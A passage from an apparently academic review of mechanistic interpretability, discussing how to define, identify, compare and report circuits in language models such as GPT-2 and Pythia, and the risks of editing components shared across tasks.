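A mechanism is more than a list of components, because the same heads can pass on different information or connect in a different order. Different heads can also perform largely the same steps, as they do for IOI in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

Ablation can establish that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, but not how the circuit produces it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show this by translating ablation studies into causal models, which need only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. None of these represents what the circuit computes in between, such as the repeated name or the place in the list.

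Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain regions. In *Neural Reuse*, Michael Anderson (2010) argued that brain circuits that form for one purpose are commonly reused for others. Brain imaging supports this, since a typical region is active in tasks from many domains, such as language, vision and movement. In Anderson's view, tasks differ more in how regions interact than in which regions they use, which favours defining circuits by their connections.

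Anderson also distinguishes a region's "working", the basic operation it performs in every task it takes part in, from its "uses" in particular tasks. A mover head could have one working and many uses. This distinction makes claims of reuse more precise, but the working can be hard to identify. For example, "copy the attended word" describes what the mover heads do in IOI but not what they do in the capitals task.

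### The case for component lists

A list of components is easier to test than an abstract description because it specifies exactly what to ablate. Other researchers can run the ablations and find that the list is wrong. An abstract description is harder to refute if its proponents can choose how it maps onto the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if this mapping is unrestricted. The assumptions include that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

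They then tested how easily such mappings can be learned. For IOI, the algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a reversible network to transform the activations in a middle layer of several Pythia models. They swapped part of the transformed activations between two prompts, reversed the transformation, and checked whether the model gave the name that the algorithm predicted.

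With a flexible enough mapping, accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. The algorithm also fitted trained models that were too small to do the task, so the experiment goes further than the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task. With linear mappings, the fit in the 410-million-parameter model changed over training much as its accuracy on the task did, and came close to perfect only at the end. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for any learned mapping. The tests for binding identifiers are less prone to this problem because they add an average difference between activations, which leaves little room for the mapping itself to do the computation.

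Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network can implement an algorithm in this weak sense, but that not every such implementation explains something. They argue that a good explanation should predict what the system does in new cases. For example, if a child has learned from pairs of shapes and faces to judge whether two pairs match in the same way, the explanation should also predict that the child will succeed with arrows. They also want explanations to help predict what a system will do after further training, which is the question behind preservation through fine-tuning.

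This reply is partly convincing. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the mapping in their proof as extreme overfitting that isn't guaranteed to extend to new inputs. The repair experiment on Colored Objects is the kind of evidence needed to support the reply. But successful prediction rules out some explanations and may still leave more than one.

### Whether a network has one circuit for a task

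Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting with circuits, they tested every part of the network on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates.
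- Starting with algorithms, they tested two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 possible locations in the network.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number fell as a network learned more gates at once, up to four. This suggests that having to share units between tasks reduces the number of alternative explanations, and language models share their components among a great many tasks.

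These counts probably exaggerate how ambiguous a typical circuit study is. XOR has only four basic inputs, so many different explanations pass the test. Some of the 85 circuits may also be others with unnecessary neurons added. A circuit for a language task must work on far more varied inputs, though a language model also has many more possible circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

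Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a behaviour needs to have a unique circuit. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise accept several circuits for one behaviour.

The lack of uniqueness matters more for claims about reuse and preservation. If each task has many valid circuits, "these tasks use the same circuit" could mean that at least one circuit works for both tasks, or that every circuit for one task also works for the other. Comparing one circuit per task, as most studies do, does not establish either claim. Low overlap between those circuits is weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms, unless an exchange test also fails.

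### Which components belong

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the mechanism's behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The second condition helps exclude background conditions. For example, stopping someone's heart stops them from reading, but the heart does much the same thing whatever they read.

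Zero ablation tests only whether removing a component changes the answer, so an MLP block that the whole model depends on will pass for almost any task. Patching comes closer to also testing whether the component is specific to the task, because patching a component has an effect only if the component responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer.

Craver's criterion allows one head to belong to any number of mechanisms, since a component must be relevant to a mechanism but need not be used only by it. It also includes components that work against the right answer, which the entity-tracking search left out. The criterion doesn't determine whether two mechanisms are the same, so it has to be combined with one of the definitions above.

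The most useful definition of a circuit for studying reuse and preservation combines a causal model of the steps with the components, at particular positions, that carry out each step. Two circuits can then share the causal model, the components or both, and anyone who claims that they are the same should specify which. The circuits in Llama-7B and Goat share the tested steps and most of the original heads. The circuits for IOI and Colored Objects share most of their heads, but only part of a detailed causal model.

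### What to report about a circuit

Other researchers can compare a circuit with their own only if the report of it includes the following:

- The unit, such as heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features, and which kinds of component the search left out.
- The connections, and whether the faithfulness test kept only those connections or every output of the selected components.
- The token positions, and which positions correspond when the comparison involves two tasks.
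- The original and altered prompts, and how far the circuit changed when the search was repeated on new samples. In the copying task, keeping the connections found in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.
- The search method, ablation method and threshold. For circuits of the same size, ACDC recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy on the copying task and EAP-IG only 2–15% in models with more than 160 million parameters. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of the ACDC circuits by a factor of two to three.
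- The results of ablating the circuit on unrelated tasks, including one with the same answer format.
- The evidence for each component's function, including the answer that the researchers predicted before an intervention and a test on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

In the copying study, the change in circuit size altered transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. The finding that the circuits did the same computation therefore depended much less on the threshold than any count of their connections did.

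### Editing and removing shared components

A circuit can look like a set of targets for changing a model's behaviour, but a component that contributes to several tasks can't be removed for only one of them. Editing its weights is more selective, though it can still have side effects. Suppose an editor changes a weight matrix *W* to

*W′* = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

For an input *x*, the component's output then changes by *u*(*v* · *x*). Another task avoids this direct effect only if its inputs to the component are orthogonal to *v*. The more tasks use the component, the harder it is to find a direction that matters to one task and is absent from the inputs of all the others.

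Li and Subramani warn that, for this reason, editing facts in a model's weights may damage other behaviours. They note earlier findings that causal tests for locating a fact are a poor guide to where to edit it, and that edits often affect more than their target. They think their results apply less to interventions that change a direction in the activations and leave whole components in place.

Before editing a component, researchers should ablate it on a range of tasks to see what else depends on it. A small effect does not show that the edit is safe, because backup heads may compensate for an ablation but not for a component that remains active and writes the wrong output. Researchers should therefore test the same tasks again after the edit. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, they would check whether an edit meant to stop a mover head from copying a name also affects the model's ability to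 name a capital.
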